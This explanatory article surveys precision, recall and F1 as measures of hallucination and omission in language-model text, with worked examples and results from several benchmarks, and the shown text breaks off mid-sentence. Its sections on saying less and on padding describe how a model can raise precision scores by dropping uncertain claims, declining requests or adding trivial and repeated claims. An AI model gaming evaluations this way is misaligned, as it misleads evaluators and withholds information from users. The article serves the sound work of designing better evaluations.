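# Precision, recall and F1 for scoring hallucination and omission in generated text

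## Unsupported claims, omitted facts and how each is counted

Precision and recall measure how well a generated text reflects its source material. Precision is the share of the text's statements that the material supports. Recall is the share of the facts the text should contain that it does contain. F1 combines the two scores in one number. All three come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. If a search returns 20 documents, 15 of them relevant, from a collection that holds 60 relevant ones, its precision is 15/20, or 0.75, and its recall is 15/60, or 0.25. Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

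People use language models to summarise documents, answer questions from documents that a search step has retrieved (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and write long factual answers. In this work, the models add material that the source does not support, which researchers usually call hallucination, and leave out material that the reader needs. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) defines both errors for the patient-record summaries that hospitals now have models draft. A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the record does not support. An omission is clinically important information in the record that is missing from the summary.

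Hallucinations and omissions can both hurt a patient. An invented penicillin allergy in a summary may keep someone from getting the best antibiotic, and a real allergy left out may lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin. A checker can compare a hallucinated statement with the source, but an omission leaves no statement to check, so someone must first decide what the summary should have included.

### Claims and support

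A whole sentence is often too large a unit to mark right or wrong. Suppose that only the dose is wrong in "She takes 5 mg of warfarin daily for atrial fibrillation". A checker who marks whole sentences has to pass or fail all of it. Many evaluators therefore first split the text into claims, which are short, self-contained statements that a checker can test separately. The warfarin sentence contains four: she takes the drug, the dose is 5 mg, she takes it daily, and the reason is atrial fibrillation. Three of the four are correct. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instruct a language model to split the text into claims, break up compound statements, avoid repetition and keep specifics such as dates and names.

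The source supports a claim when it provides sufficient evidence for it. An unsupported claim may contradict the source or add something that the source does not mention. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, distinguished these cases in a dataset of questions, reference passages and model answers. Their annotators could label a sentence as contradicted or as not mentioned, and both labels counted as unfaithful. Additions may well be more common than contradictions. Jafari and colleagues checked long answers from six models against retrieved evidence, and claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted were the largest group for every model and every set of questions.

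Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that a correct detail absent from the reference is unfaithful to it without being false. A text can also be faithful but false when it accurately repeats a mistake in its source.

Some claims are also hard to label as simply supported or unsupported. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a basketball report which says that one player led his team with 18 points and a second player "added" 15. The second player did score 15, but for the opposing team. Reiter would count the statement as a hallucination because it misleads readers. A claim-by-claim check could easily pass it, because splitting the text removes the context that makes "added" misleading. Other cases are arguable, such as whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close".

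### Omissions and the reference list

To count omissions, an evaluator needs a reference list of the facts the text is expected to contain. An omission is a fact on that list that the text does not convey. Lin and colleagues judge separately whether each sentence in the patient's record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. A sentence counts as an omission only if it belongs and is not covered. Hospital records contain many routine lines, such as a note that every other body system was normal on review, which a good summary can drop without loss.

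Whoever draws up the reference list decides what recall measures, and the list need not match what a good writer would include. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) study AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They list facts from the transcript and check whether each one appears in the note. They acknowledge that this standard is stricter than adequate documentation requires, because a concise note can legitimately leave out some of those facts.

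### Two scores with two denominators

With claims on one side and listed facts on the other, the definitions for text are short:

Precision = supported claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text

Recall = listed facts that the text conveys ÷ all facts on the reference list

The per-claim hallucination rate is one minus precision. Both have the number of claims the model writes as their denominator, while recall's denominator doesn't depend on the length of the generated text.

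The two denominators can differ greatly. On one set of questions in the study by Jafari and colleagues, the reference lists averaged 7.4 facts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims for every listed fact. It had the highest recall of the six models, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. Length alone does not explain the scores, because OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote about five claims per listed fact and had nearly as high a recall, 42.6%, with the highest precision, 38.6%.

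An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A source contains 10 facts that matter, and three models each summarise it. For simplicity, every supported claim conveys exactly one listed fact. (In real texts a claim can have full support and still convey nothing on the list, such as a patient's remark about the parking.)

| Summary | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Listed facts omitted | Precision | Recall |
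|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

A buyer who compares hallucination rates will rank A first with 0%, then B with 20% and C with 25%. Ranking by omissions reverses this order. Summary A contains no errors, but it omits six of the ten important facts.

Real models produce the same pattern. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked six models to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races, for which timing data provide a complete list of the facts relevant to each decision. In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but it averaged about four claims per answer, covered 0.46 of the facts, and ranked last by F1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged nearly twelve claims per answer and had lower precision, about 0.82, but it covered 0.84 of the facts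 and ranked first.

### Correct, extra, omitted, incorrect

An unsupported claim and an omitted fact are often one error, although the example treats them as separate. If a summary gives the wrong dose of a drug, it contradicts the source and also omits the right dose. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) presents a metric with four labels, including one for this case. The metric compares a text with structured data made up of triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Marie Curie, birth year, 1867".

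| Label | Meaning | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The text conveys the unit accurately | Raises both |
| Extra | The text contains a unit that is absent from the data | Lowers precision |
| Omitted | The data contain a unit that is absent from the text | Lowers recall |
| Incorrect | The text conveys the unit in a distorted form | Lowers both |

Precision is the number of correct units divided by the total of correct, extra and incorrect units. Recall divides the same number by the total of correct, omitted and incorrect units.

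Efimov-Zhang and colleagues score a text about Marie Curie against data containing five units: her birth in Warsaw, her birth year, her field, her discovery of radium and the year of her death. The text wrongly gives her birthplace as Krakow, gives the birth year, field and discovery correctly, and omits the year of death. It also adds two facts that are not in the data, her move to Paris and her marriage to Pierre Curie. Three of the six units in the text are correct, so precision is 0.50. The text correctly reports three of the five units in the data, so recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.55. Both added facts are true of the real Marie Curie, but they lower precision because the text is scored only against the data.

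The line between incorrect and omitted is a convention. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues call a triple incorrect when one of its three elements is wrong or when its subject and object are swapped, and omitted when two or more elements are wrong. For example, a unit is incorrect if the text gives Confucius's birthplace as Korea instead of Shandong. If the data list Paris as the capital of France and the text has Berlin as the capital of Germany, the unit about Paris is omitted.

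This choice does not necessarily change the scores. An incorrect unit adds one to the denominators of both precision and recall, and so does an omitted unit paired with an extra one. Summary B could therefore contain either two garbled facts, or two invented facts and two unrelated omissions, and its precision and recall would be 0.8 in both cases. An editor would have two errors to fix in the first case and four in the second, so anyone who wants to repair a text needs the labels as well as the scores.

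Other formulas count the garbled fact differently. *Agents-K1* (Cao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) scores the items that its system extracts from scientific papers. A judge, which is a language model instructed to check the output for errors, counts the wrong items and the important items that are missing. Wrong items lower precision and missing items lower recall, as usual, but recall is calculated as correct items divided by correct plus missing items, with no separate term for garbled ones. On the Marie Curie text, this formula gives a recall of 0.75, unless the judge also lists the true birthplace as missing, while the formula of Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gives 0.60. Recall figures from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows how each paper counts garbled facts.

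All of these counts give every error the same weight. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues concede that human readers may give partial credit for a triple with one wrong element, while their metric gives none. A larger problem is that the counts ignore severity. Reiter contrasts a consultation summary that wrongly says the patient is vomiting, which could lead to the wrong care, with one that wrongly says the patient's wife is vomiting, which probably changes nothing. Each counts as one unsupported claim. Reiter also notes that even the number of errors in a text can depend on how the checker analyses it.

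### Scores of a text and scores of a detector

Many papers on hallucination report precision, recall and F1 for a detector, a tool that flags errors in text. The terms and formulas are the same as for scoring generated text, but the scores evaluate the detector.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a detector flagged 916 of 2,700 model responses as containing unsupported content. The responses came from RAGTruth, a public collection in which human annotators have marked the hallucinated passages. According to those annotations, 740 of the flagged responses contained hallucinations and 176 did not, so the detector's precision is 740/916, or about 0.81. This figure measures how often the detector's flags are correct, not the precision of the texts, which is the share of their claims that are supported.

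Recall changes meaning even more when a hallucination detector is being scored. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the exact hallucinated passages in RAGTruth responses. Their precision is the share of flagged characters that annotators also marked, and their recall is the share of marked characters that the detector flagged. The detector reached an F1 of 63.3 out of 100 on this task, and 84.8 on the easier task of deciding whether a response contains any hallucination. Low recall here means that the detector missed hallucinations. Recall doesn't measure omitted facts, because they have no characters to mark. Given summary A, such a detector would be right to flag nothing, and the six omitted facts would not affect its score.

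The F1 of 0.61 that Santillana reports for grok-4.3 in Portuguese measures something different from that 63.3, although the two are almost equal on the same scale. Santillana's score is for explanations of motor races that were accurate but left out more than half of the relevant facts, while the 63.3 is for a tool's ability to find mistakes.

Detector scores also depend heavily on the kind of errors in the test set. Chen and colleagues report that a trained detector scored an F1 of 99.6% on a collection where a model had produced the hallucinations on request, but only 66% to 69% on collections where they occurred naturally.

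Both uses can appear in a single paper. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give the Marie Curie text an F1 of 0.55 and their best error-labelling model an F1 of 91.7% on test data with planted errors. Unlike the detector of Dong and colleagues, their model looks for omitted units. But the 91.7% measures how well the model finds and labels errors, so a text with many omissions would not lower it if the model found them all.

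## Measuring the share of supported claims, and why it rewards saying less

Most tools that check long generated texts for hallucination measure precision, because precision needs no reference list. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that later tools build on.

### Splitting, checking and counting

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people, choosing biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. One group of annotators split each biography into short facts, on average between 26 and 41 depending on the system. Another group set aside the facts irrelevant to the request and checked the rest against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of all the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

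The irrelevant facts stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score just as errors did. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and without those facts its score would have been about 85%. Deciding which facts to exclude can therefore affect the score as much as checking them.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the procedure. One language model splits the text into facts, a search step fetches passages from Wikipedia, and another model uses the passages to label each fact true or false. For each of the three systems, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

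The choice of models for these steps affects the scores much more than the ranking. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the commercial models with open ones and rescored biographies written by ten language models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.99, but GPT-4's biographies, which had scored 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original versions, scored 50.1%. Precision figures are therefore comparable only if the same pipeline produced them.

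Biographies are also unusually easy to check. Other texts mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons, such as the statement that a plant pigment "is like a superhero cape". FActScore's splitting step extracts all of these, and sometimes produces claims that nobody could look up, such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify "he". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced a successor that keeps only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extraction model reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can replace a pronoun with a name. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from creative stories and 2.31 from continuations of recent non-fiction books.

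VeriScore then enters each claim into Google Search and compares it with up to ten results. The claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. When human annotators did this for 320 claims, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The search results did not settle the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so a poor search can also lower the score.

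Researchers still use VeriScore, in whole or in part. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on it to make a faster metric, and Jafari and colleagues reused its extraction step in 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure of long answers, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. VeriScore's final score is an F1 that combines precision with a rough recall based on a target number of supported claims. Song and colleagues added recall so that a very short or incomplete answer could not get a perfect score.

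### Why deleting claims raises precision

A writer can raise precision by adding supported claims or by removing unsupported ones, and removing is easier. Suppose that a text has *N* claims and an expected precision of *P*, and that the writer considers deleting one claim whose chance of being supported is *q*. The expected number of supported claims falls from *NP* to *NP* − *q*, and the number of claims falls to *N* − 1. The new precision is

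(*NP* − *q*) ÷ (*N* − 1),

which is higher than *P* whenever *q* is lower than *P*. Deleting a claim therefore pays if the claim is less certain than the average of the text, even if it is very probably true.

If a text makes five claims with chances of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being supported, its expected precision is about 0.80. Deleting the least certain claim raises expected precision to 0.85. Repeating this raises it to 0.90, 0.945 and finally 0.99, when one claim remains. On average, three of the four deleted claims would have been supported.

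A model could raise its precision on the FActScore biographies by saying less in two ways. It could stop early, because precision was markedly lower in the later part of a biography for all three systems. It could also decline to write about obscure people, because precision fell as the people became more obscure, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. FActScore leaves declined requests out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14% of requests, and Min and colleagues presume that this raised its score.

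Precision also doesn't measure how much a text contains. When Min and colleagues compared 12 language models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4 wrote about 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT about 37. Two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, also had similar precision, although Vicuna wrote about 51 facts and Alpaca about 17.

Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the share of declined requests and the average number of facts next to the score. Their software also includes a length penalty. According to its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the penalty lowers the score of a text with fewer than 10 facts, or roughly two sentences, and users can switch it off. It affects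 only the shortest answers, so a biography with 10 facts is not penalized whether Wikipedia has 12 facts about the person or 500.

### When a short answer deserves its score

Some short answers are precise without being evasive. If a source contains four facts that matter, a summary that correctly states all four is complete. The task may also let the writer choose what to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) has models write from a given set of claims, and scores them on precision alone when they may leave some out and on F1 when they must include them all.

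A model can also be right to leave out what it doesn't know. If only 16% of what ChatGPT wrote about the most obscure people was correct, readers would have been better off with two reliable sentences than a full page. Whether an outright refusal should count as a failure depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Brevity does not guarantee precision, either. In one experiment, *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trained a model to prefer the shortest of several candidate answers. Its answers contained very few claims but still had poor precision. Deleting claims raises precision only if it removes the doubtful ones, and a model that just writes less may keep them.

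Precision alone can't separate a concise answer from an evasive one. For that, an evaluator needs to know which facts were available and relevant.

### Formula 1 explanations

The timing data in Santillana's Formula 1 study come close to providing this knowledge. Santillana built 7,253 tasks from 150 races and used fixed rules to derive the facts that each answer should cover. One kind of task concerns the undercut, in which a driver changes tyres before a rival to gain time on the fresh set. The answer should cover the laps on which the two drivers stopped, whether the move worked and how much time it gained.

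The models received the data and a neutral prompt that did not specify a length. A language model then extracted the claims from each answer, and a program compared them with the data. To check the program, Santillana ran it on template texts. Texts with only true statements scored 1.0, and those with planted errors scored 0.59.

The main comparison used a sample of 207 tasks from the 2025 season. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, for five of the models.

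| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 / 0.838 / 0.858 | 0.901 / 0.710 / 0.794 | 0.887 / 0.462 / 0.608 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 / 0.528 / 0.654 | 0.867 / 0.499 / 0.634 | 0.886 / 0.511 / 0.648 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 / 0.469 / 0.598 | 0.845 / 0.451 / 0.588 | 0.855 / 0.483 / 0.617 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 / 0.420 / 0.555 | 0.863 / 0.473 / 0.611 | 0.850 / 0.493 / 0.624 |
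| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 / 0.763 / 0.790 | 0.841 / 0.719 / 0.776 | 0.855 / 0.495 / 0.627 |

The rankings by precision and by F1 differ in all three languages, but grok-4.3 drops from first on precision to last on F1 only in Portuguese, where the margins are small. It leads gpt-5.5 there by 0.001 on precision, and all five F1 scores lie between 0.61 and 0.65. In English and Spanish, grok-4.3 comes first on both measures.

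DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better example. In English and Spanish, it has the lowest precision of the five models but the second-highest F1, because it covers more than 70% of the facts while three of the others cover about half or less. More generally, precision is a poor guide to coverage. In English, the five models differ by at most 6 percentage points in precision but by up to 42 in recall.

The hosting platform's content filter blocked 71 English inputs for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models with the highest F1, so their English scores come from a smaller set of tasks. In Spanish the filter blocked only three inputs, and the same two models led.

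Recall might be low because the prompt never asked for completeness. Santillana tested this in English with a second prompt that told the models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Recall rose for two of the five models, but grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88, so precision alone would not have revealed the drop.

Such a large fall is strange, given that the instruction was to cover more. Santillana reports that the claim extractor sometimes failed under heavy use and recorded zeros. These zeros lowered recall and reversed a ranking until a second scoring corrected it. A similar fault could have caused this result, so the test is weak evidence that better prompts cannot help.

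Santillana repeated the comparison with weather forecasts written from US government records. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 again had the lowest precision and by far the highest F1, both 0.86. The other four models had precision between 0.91 and 0.95. Santillana calls the effect milder than in Formula 1 because a weather record contains only a few facts, but those four models still left out about half of them.

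The Formula 1 study also shows that good coverage need not take more claims. Before training on template explanations, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 7.0 claims per answer, with a precision of 0.825 and a recall of 0.666. After training, it averaged 5.6 claims, with a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.968. The templates state the same facts that are on the list, so the model might do much worse on other texts.

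Even this list is complete only for the types of fact that Santillana's rules derive. The extractor ignores other claims, including invented ones. For example, one model was asked about a driver who had held off a rival for two laps. It said the driver's teammate was Verstappen and mentioned a championship fight. Neither detail was in the data it received, but its answer got a perfect precision score.

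### Objects in image descriptions

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in models that describe images, where annotators can list the objects in each picture. *AMBER* (2023), a benchmark for such models, uses two measures:

CHAIR = 1 − (mentioned objects that are in the image ÷ all mentioned objects)

Cover = mentioned objects that are in the image ÷ all listed objects

CHAIR is the hallucination rate measured over objects instead of claims, and Cover is recall. A description that mentions only one obvious object gets a perfect CHAIR of zero. AMBER's overall score does not correct for this, because it combines CHAIR with the results of a separate yes-or-no test and leaves out Cover.

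In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) added F1-Gen, the harmonic mean of precision (1 − CHAIR) and Cover. They used it to compare methods that train a model to prefer accurate descriptions to hallucinated ones. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 13B, in percent. SCPO is their method, and DPO is a standard method that they applied to the same training data.

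| Training against hallucination | CHAIR (lower is better) | Cover | F1-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| HSA-DPO | 2.1 | 47.3 | 63.8 |
| RLHF-V | 6.3 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| SCPO | 3.8 | 53.1 | 68.4 |
| DPO | 4.9 | 55.7 | 70.3 |

HSA-DPO removes about three quarters of the hallucination and has the best CHAIR score in the table, but it also lowers coverage by three points, and its F1-Gen is lower than the untrained model's. A user who relies on every object in the description might still gladly accept that trade. RLHF-V reduces hallucination less and loses more coverage. Li and colleagues took the figures for these two methods from earlier papers, so differences in testing may have affected the comparison.

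SCPO and DPO both improve CHAIR and coverage, so a model can hallucinate less without saying less. Which method looks better depends on the score, because SCPO has the lower CHAIR while DPO has the higher coverage and F1-Gen.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that intervene during text generation, without retraining the model, on three models of about seven billion parameters each. For one of these, LLaVA-NeXT, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination correlated with the share of objects covered at 0.70, and at 0.73 on a second set of images. Each correlation is based on only seven points, the unmodified model and the six methods, but the pattern mostly holds for the other two models.

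The loss of coverage varies widely. On the second set of images, the method CEI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucination from 46.6% to 31.0%, but object recall fell from 79.6% to 68.6%. On AMBER, the method AFTER reduced the share of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions with a hallucination from 50.3% to 35.6%, and coverage fell from 61.1% to 58.7%. The F1 score, calculated with F1-Gen's formula, fell from 73.0 to 71.9.

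There are exceptions. On AMBER, AFTER slightly reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations and raised its coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. The method M3ID increased hallucinations and lowered coverage in InstructBLIP, the third model. Word counts can also miss a loss of coverage. On the second set of images, AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions from 173 to 216 tokens (words or parts of words), but they mentioned fewer of the objects in the picture.

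### Padding with trivial claims

Precision also rises when a model adds claims to a text that are almost certain to be true. *Core* (2024) describes two ways to do this. A model can state vague facts that hold for nearly any answer to the question, such as that the subject of a biography is a person, or it can repeat and paraphrase the facts it is most certain of.

Summary B in the earlier example has eight supported claims and two invented ones. If it also restated those eight supported claims and added two trivial ones that are supported, 18 of its 20 claims would be supported. Its precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 and its hallucination rate would halve, although both invented claims would still be there and the reader would have learned nothing new.

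Padding can still raise the score when the evaluation includes recall. The padded summary covers the same eight of the ten listed facts, so its recall stays at 0.8, while its F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.85. VeriScore measures recall by counting supported claims up to a target number, so padding can raise recall too.

The splitting step can also produce padding that the writer never intended. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, another pipeline from 2024, turned one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Because these claims overlap, the one statement counts several times in the final score. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim to check.

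*Core* addresses padding by counting only claims that are informative and unique. VeriScore's narrower definition of a claim removes some of the same material, and annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's about 93% of the time. But a repeated fact is still verifiable, so an evaluator using VeriScore also has to merge duplicates to stop padding.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a cruder form of padding, aimed at automatic metrics that may be sensitive to superficial features of a text. The experiment added phrases with no factual content to summaries, including "The summary entails information in the document." A pipeline that keeps only verifiable claims about the world should ignore such a sentence, but a metric that scores the whole summary at once has no step for removing it.

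## Deciding which facts a text should have contained

Recall requires a reference list of facts, which most texts do not come with. Santillana could derive one from Formula 1 timing data, but evaluators usually build the list from the source, from documents retrieved by a search, or from a human-written text. Some skip the list and set a target number of facts. The method can affect recall more than the model that wrote the text does.

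An evaluator who has a list of facts must still check which ones the text conveys. *LongRecall* (2025) defines a listed fact as covered if one claim in the text entails it or if several claims together do. For example, a note might state in one place that a patient takes warfarin and in another that warfarin thins the blood. These statements cover the listed fact "takes a blood thinner" only when combined. A text with 20 claims has more than a million combinations of claims, so a program cannot realistically test them all against every listed fact.

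### Every fact in the source

The simplest list contains every fact in the source. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, used such lists to score five language models' summaries of Arabic articles. Each of six judge models extracted claims from the articles and checked what share of those claims the summaries supported, a score that Alotaibi and colleagues call completeness.

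| Judge | Claims extracted per article | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-27b | 13.95 | 0.290 |
| ALLaM | 15.65 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2-72B | 15.75 | 0.366 |
| Jais-70b | 15.78 | 0.311 |
| Llama-70B | 15.91 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o | 22.44 | 0.144 |

GPT-4o extracted the most claims and gave the lowest scores. Gemma extracted the fewest, and its scores were twice as high as GPT-4o's. Alotaibi and colleagues point out that a judge which extracts fewer, broader claims may give the same summary a higher completeness score. But the size of the claims can't be the only cause, because four of the judges extracted almost the same number and their scores still ranged from 0.233 to 0.798. The judges probably also differ in what they count as support.

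The choice of summariser mattered less. Averaged over all the judges, completeness ranged from 0.209 for Jais-70b's summaries to 0.465 for ALLaM's. The judges agreed much more on rankings than on scores, with all six ranking Jais-70b's summaries last and five ranking ALLaM's first. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore advise comparing summaries only when the same judge has scored them.

Splitting a source into smaller facts can raise or lower recall. Suppose a source states that a patient is allergic to penicillin, that she has an appointment in June, and that she takes 5 mg of warfarin daily for atrial fibrillation. One evaluator lists these as three facts, while another splits the warfarin fact into drug, dose, frequency and reason, and so lists six. The first summary mentions the allergy, the appointment and the warfarin, but leaves out the dose, frequency and reason. Its recall is 2/3 on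 the short list and 3/6 on the long one. The second summary contains only the full warfarin fact, so its recall is 1/3 on the short list and 4/6 on the long one. The summaries therefore rank in opposite orders on the two lists, because splitting gives more weight to whatever the source describes in most detail.

Listing every fact in the source also limits the score a summary can get. If an article contains 100 facts and the summary has room for 20, a perfect summary has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. An evaluator can prune the list first, as Lin and colleagues did with patients' records, but recall then also depends on which facts the evaluator chose to keep.

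### Facts from retrieved documents

A request such as "Tell me about George Washington" comes with no source text. Jafari and colleagues build the list of expected facts from documents retrieved for each request. They used Wikipedia for biographies and Google Search for LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. A language model extracts facts from each passage, and the procedure then groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group. A judge rates the remaining facts for importance so that the evaluator can rank them and drop the least important.

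Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongForm and LongFact. A language model wrote LongForm's prompts to fit existing documents. The lists averaged 11.4 facts for biographies, 10.2 for LongForm and 7.4 for LongFact. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, as percentages, with every listed fact counting equally.

| Model | Biographies | LongForm | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
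| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 / 5.0 / 4.0 | 22.7 / 5.3 / 5.3 | 35.9 / 30.3 / 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.0 / 9.9 / 8.3 | 27.7 / 8.5 / 8.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 / 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 / 3.0 / 3.0 | 20.1 / 4.4 / 4.2 | 36.5 / 34.7 / 30.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 / 4.8 / 4.8 | 20.7 / 6.2 / 6.0 | 35.5 / 37.9 / 32.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 / 8.2 | 33.4 / 7.2 / 8.6 | 38.6 / 42.6 / 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 / 9.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 / 8.2 | 28.6 / 44.4 / 30.4 |

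(Some F1 scores are lower than both precision and recall because Jafari and colleagues score each answer separately and then average.)

According to the abstract, current models do substantially better on precision than on recall. The table supports this for biographies and LongForm, where all six models have higher precision. But on LongFact, Mistral, GPT-4o mini and Gemini have higher recall than precision, and the six-model averages are 37.0% for recall and 34.9% for precision. The paper's discussion of LongFact mistakenly gives GPT-4o mini an F1 of 44.4%, which is Gemini's recall in the table. GPT-4o mini's F1 is 36.8%.

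Jafari and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's biographies against Wikipedia and found a precision of only 13.3%. Min and colleagues also used Wikipedia, and found a precision of 58.3% for ChatGPT's biographies of the same people. A later model from the same company is unlikely to be that much worse, so the passages Jafari and colleagues retrieved probably lacked evidence for many true claims. Their reference list came from the same passages and would have the same gaps. They acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting evidence can distort recall.

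Retrieval can also put false statements on the list. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that a model may score lower on recall for leaving out misinformation that appears in the background documents.

### Three ways to find missing facts

Dejl and colleagues compared three automatic methods of finding facts that appear in a set of background texts but not in an answer. All three then calculate recall in the usual way.

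The entailment method splits the background texts and the answer into claims and discards background claims that are irrelevant to the question. A language model then judges, pair by pair, whether one claim implies another. A background claim counts as covered if a claim in the answer implies it, either directly or through a chain of other claims. The number of judgements grows quickly with the number of claims, reaching 5,940 for 20 claims in the answer and 60 in the background texts.

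In the question-and-answer method, a model writes questions about the content of the texts and answers them once from each background text and once from the answer under test. It then compares only replies to the same question, so the method needs fewer comparisons.

The end-to-end method is the simplest. One model receives the question, the background texts and the answer together, and lists the covered and missing facts directly.

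Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on answers with known gaps, using WikiContradict and ConflictBank. In both collections, background texts contradict each other, and each answer reflects a known subset of them. An answer that gives only one side of a conflict should not score as complete. The collections do not supply an exact correct score, so they measured how often each method's scores matched expectations like this one. They ran every method with five open models.

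The entailment method did worst with every model on both collections. The best end-to-end version matched the expectations 85% of the time on average, and the best question-and-answer version 81%. Dejl and colleagues also checked the methods by hand on 50 WikiContradict samples. The end-to-end method produced fully correct lists of covered and missing facts for 88% of the samples, the question-and-answer method for 66% and the entailment method for 48%.

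This is likely because the entailment method judges each pair of claims without the surrounding text, so it can misread them. In the two longer methods, an error at one stage can also carry over to the next. The end-to-end method avoids both problems because one model processes everything at once.

On ConflictBank, where the texts are long, the simple method sometimes failed to match a fact in the answer with the same fact worded differently, and the question-and-answer method did better with three of the five models. The simple method's results also varied more with the choice of model. The tests are narrow, and their results may not carry over to ordinary omissions, because a model may find it easier to spot that one side of a conflict is missing than to spot a missing date or dose.

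Dejl and colleagues then used the best versions of the two better methods to score answers to 500 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with three web texts as background. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first under both methods, but its answers scored 0.71 with the question-and-answer method and 0.83 with the end-to-end method. Dejl and colleagues think the first score is lower because the questions break the background texts into more facts.

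### A human-written reference

An evaluator can also take the list from a text a person wrote for the same task, such as a clinician's note on the same consultation. This deals with the problem of length, because the person has already decided what to leave out.

However, the list then reflects one writer's choices. If two clinicians each write a note containing ten facts, with seven in common, each note has a recall of 0.7 when scored against the other, although both may be good. The list also includes any mistakes the writer made, and clinicians' reference notes do contain errors.

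Using several writers reduces the dependence on one person's choices. In the pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, evaluators collect several human summaries of the same material and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. A text therefore loses little for omitting a fact that only one writer mentioned. The method requires several human summaries for every item in the test set.

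### A target number instead of a list

Wei, Yang and colleagues did without a list in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the LongFact prompts. They chose a number, *K*, of supported claims that a good answer should contain, and defined recall as

Recall at *K* = supported claims ÷ *K*, with a maximum of 1.

F1 at *K* is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. It can be higher for a text with unsupported claims than for a text with none. With *K* = 64, a text with 32 supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A text with 64 supported and 32 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

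The algebra shows how strong this incentive is. For a text with *N* claims, of which *S* are supported, and as long as *S* is below *K*,

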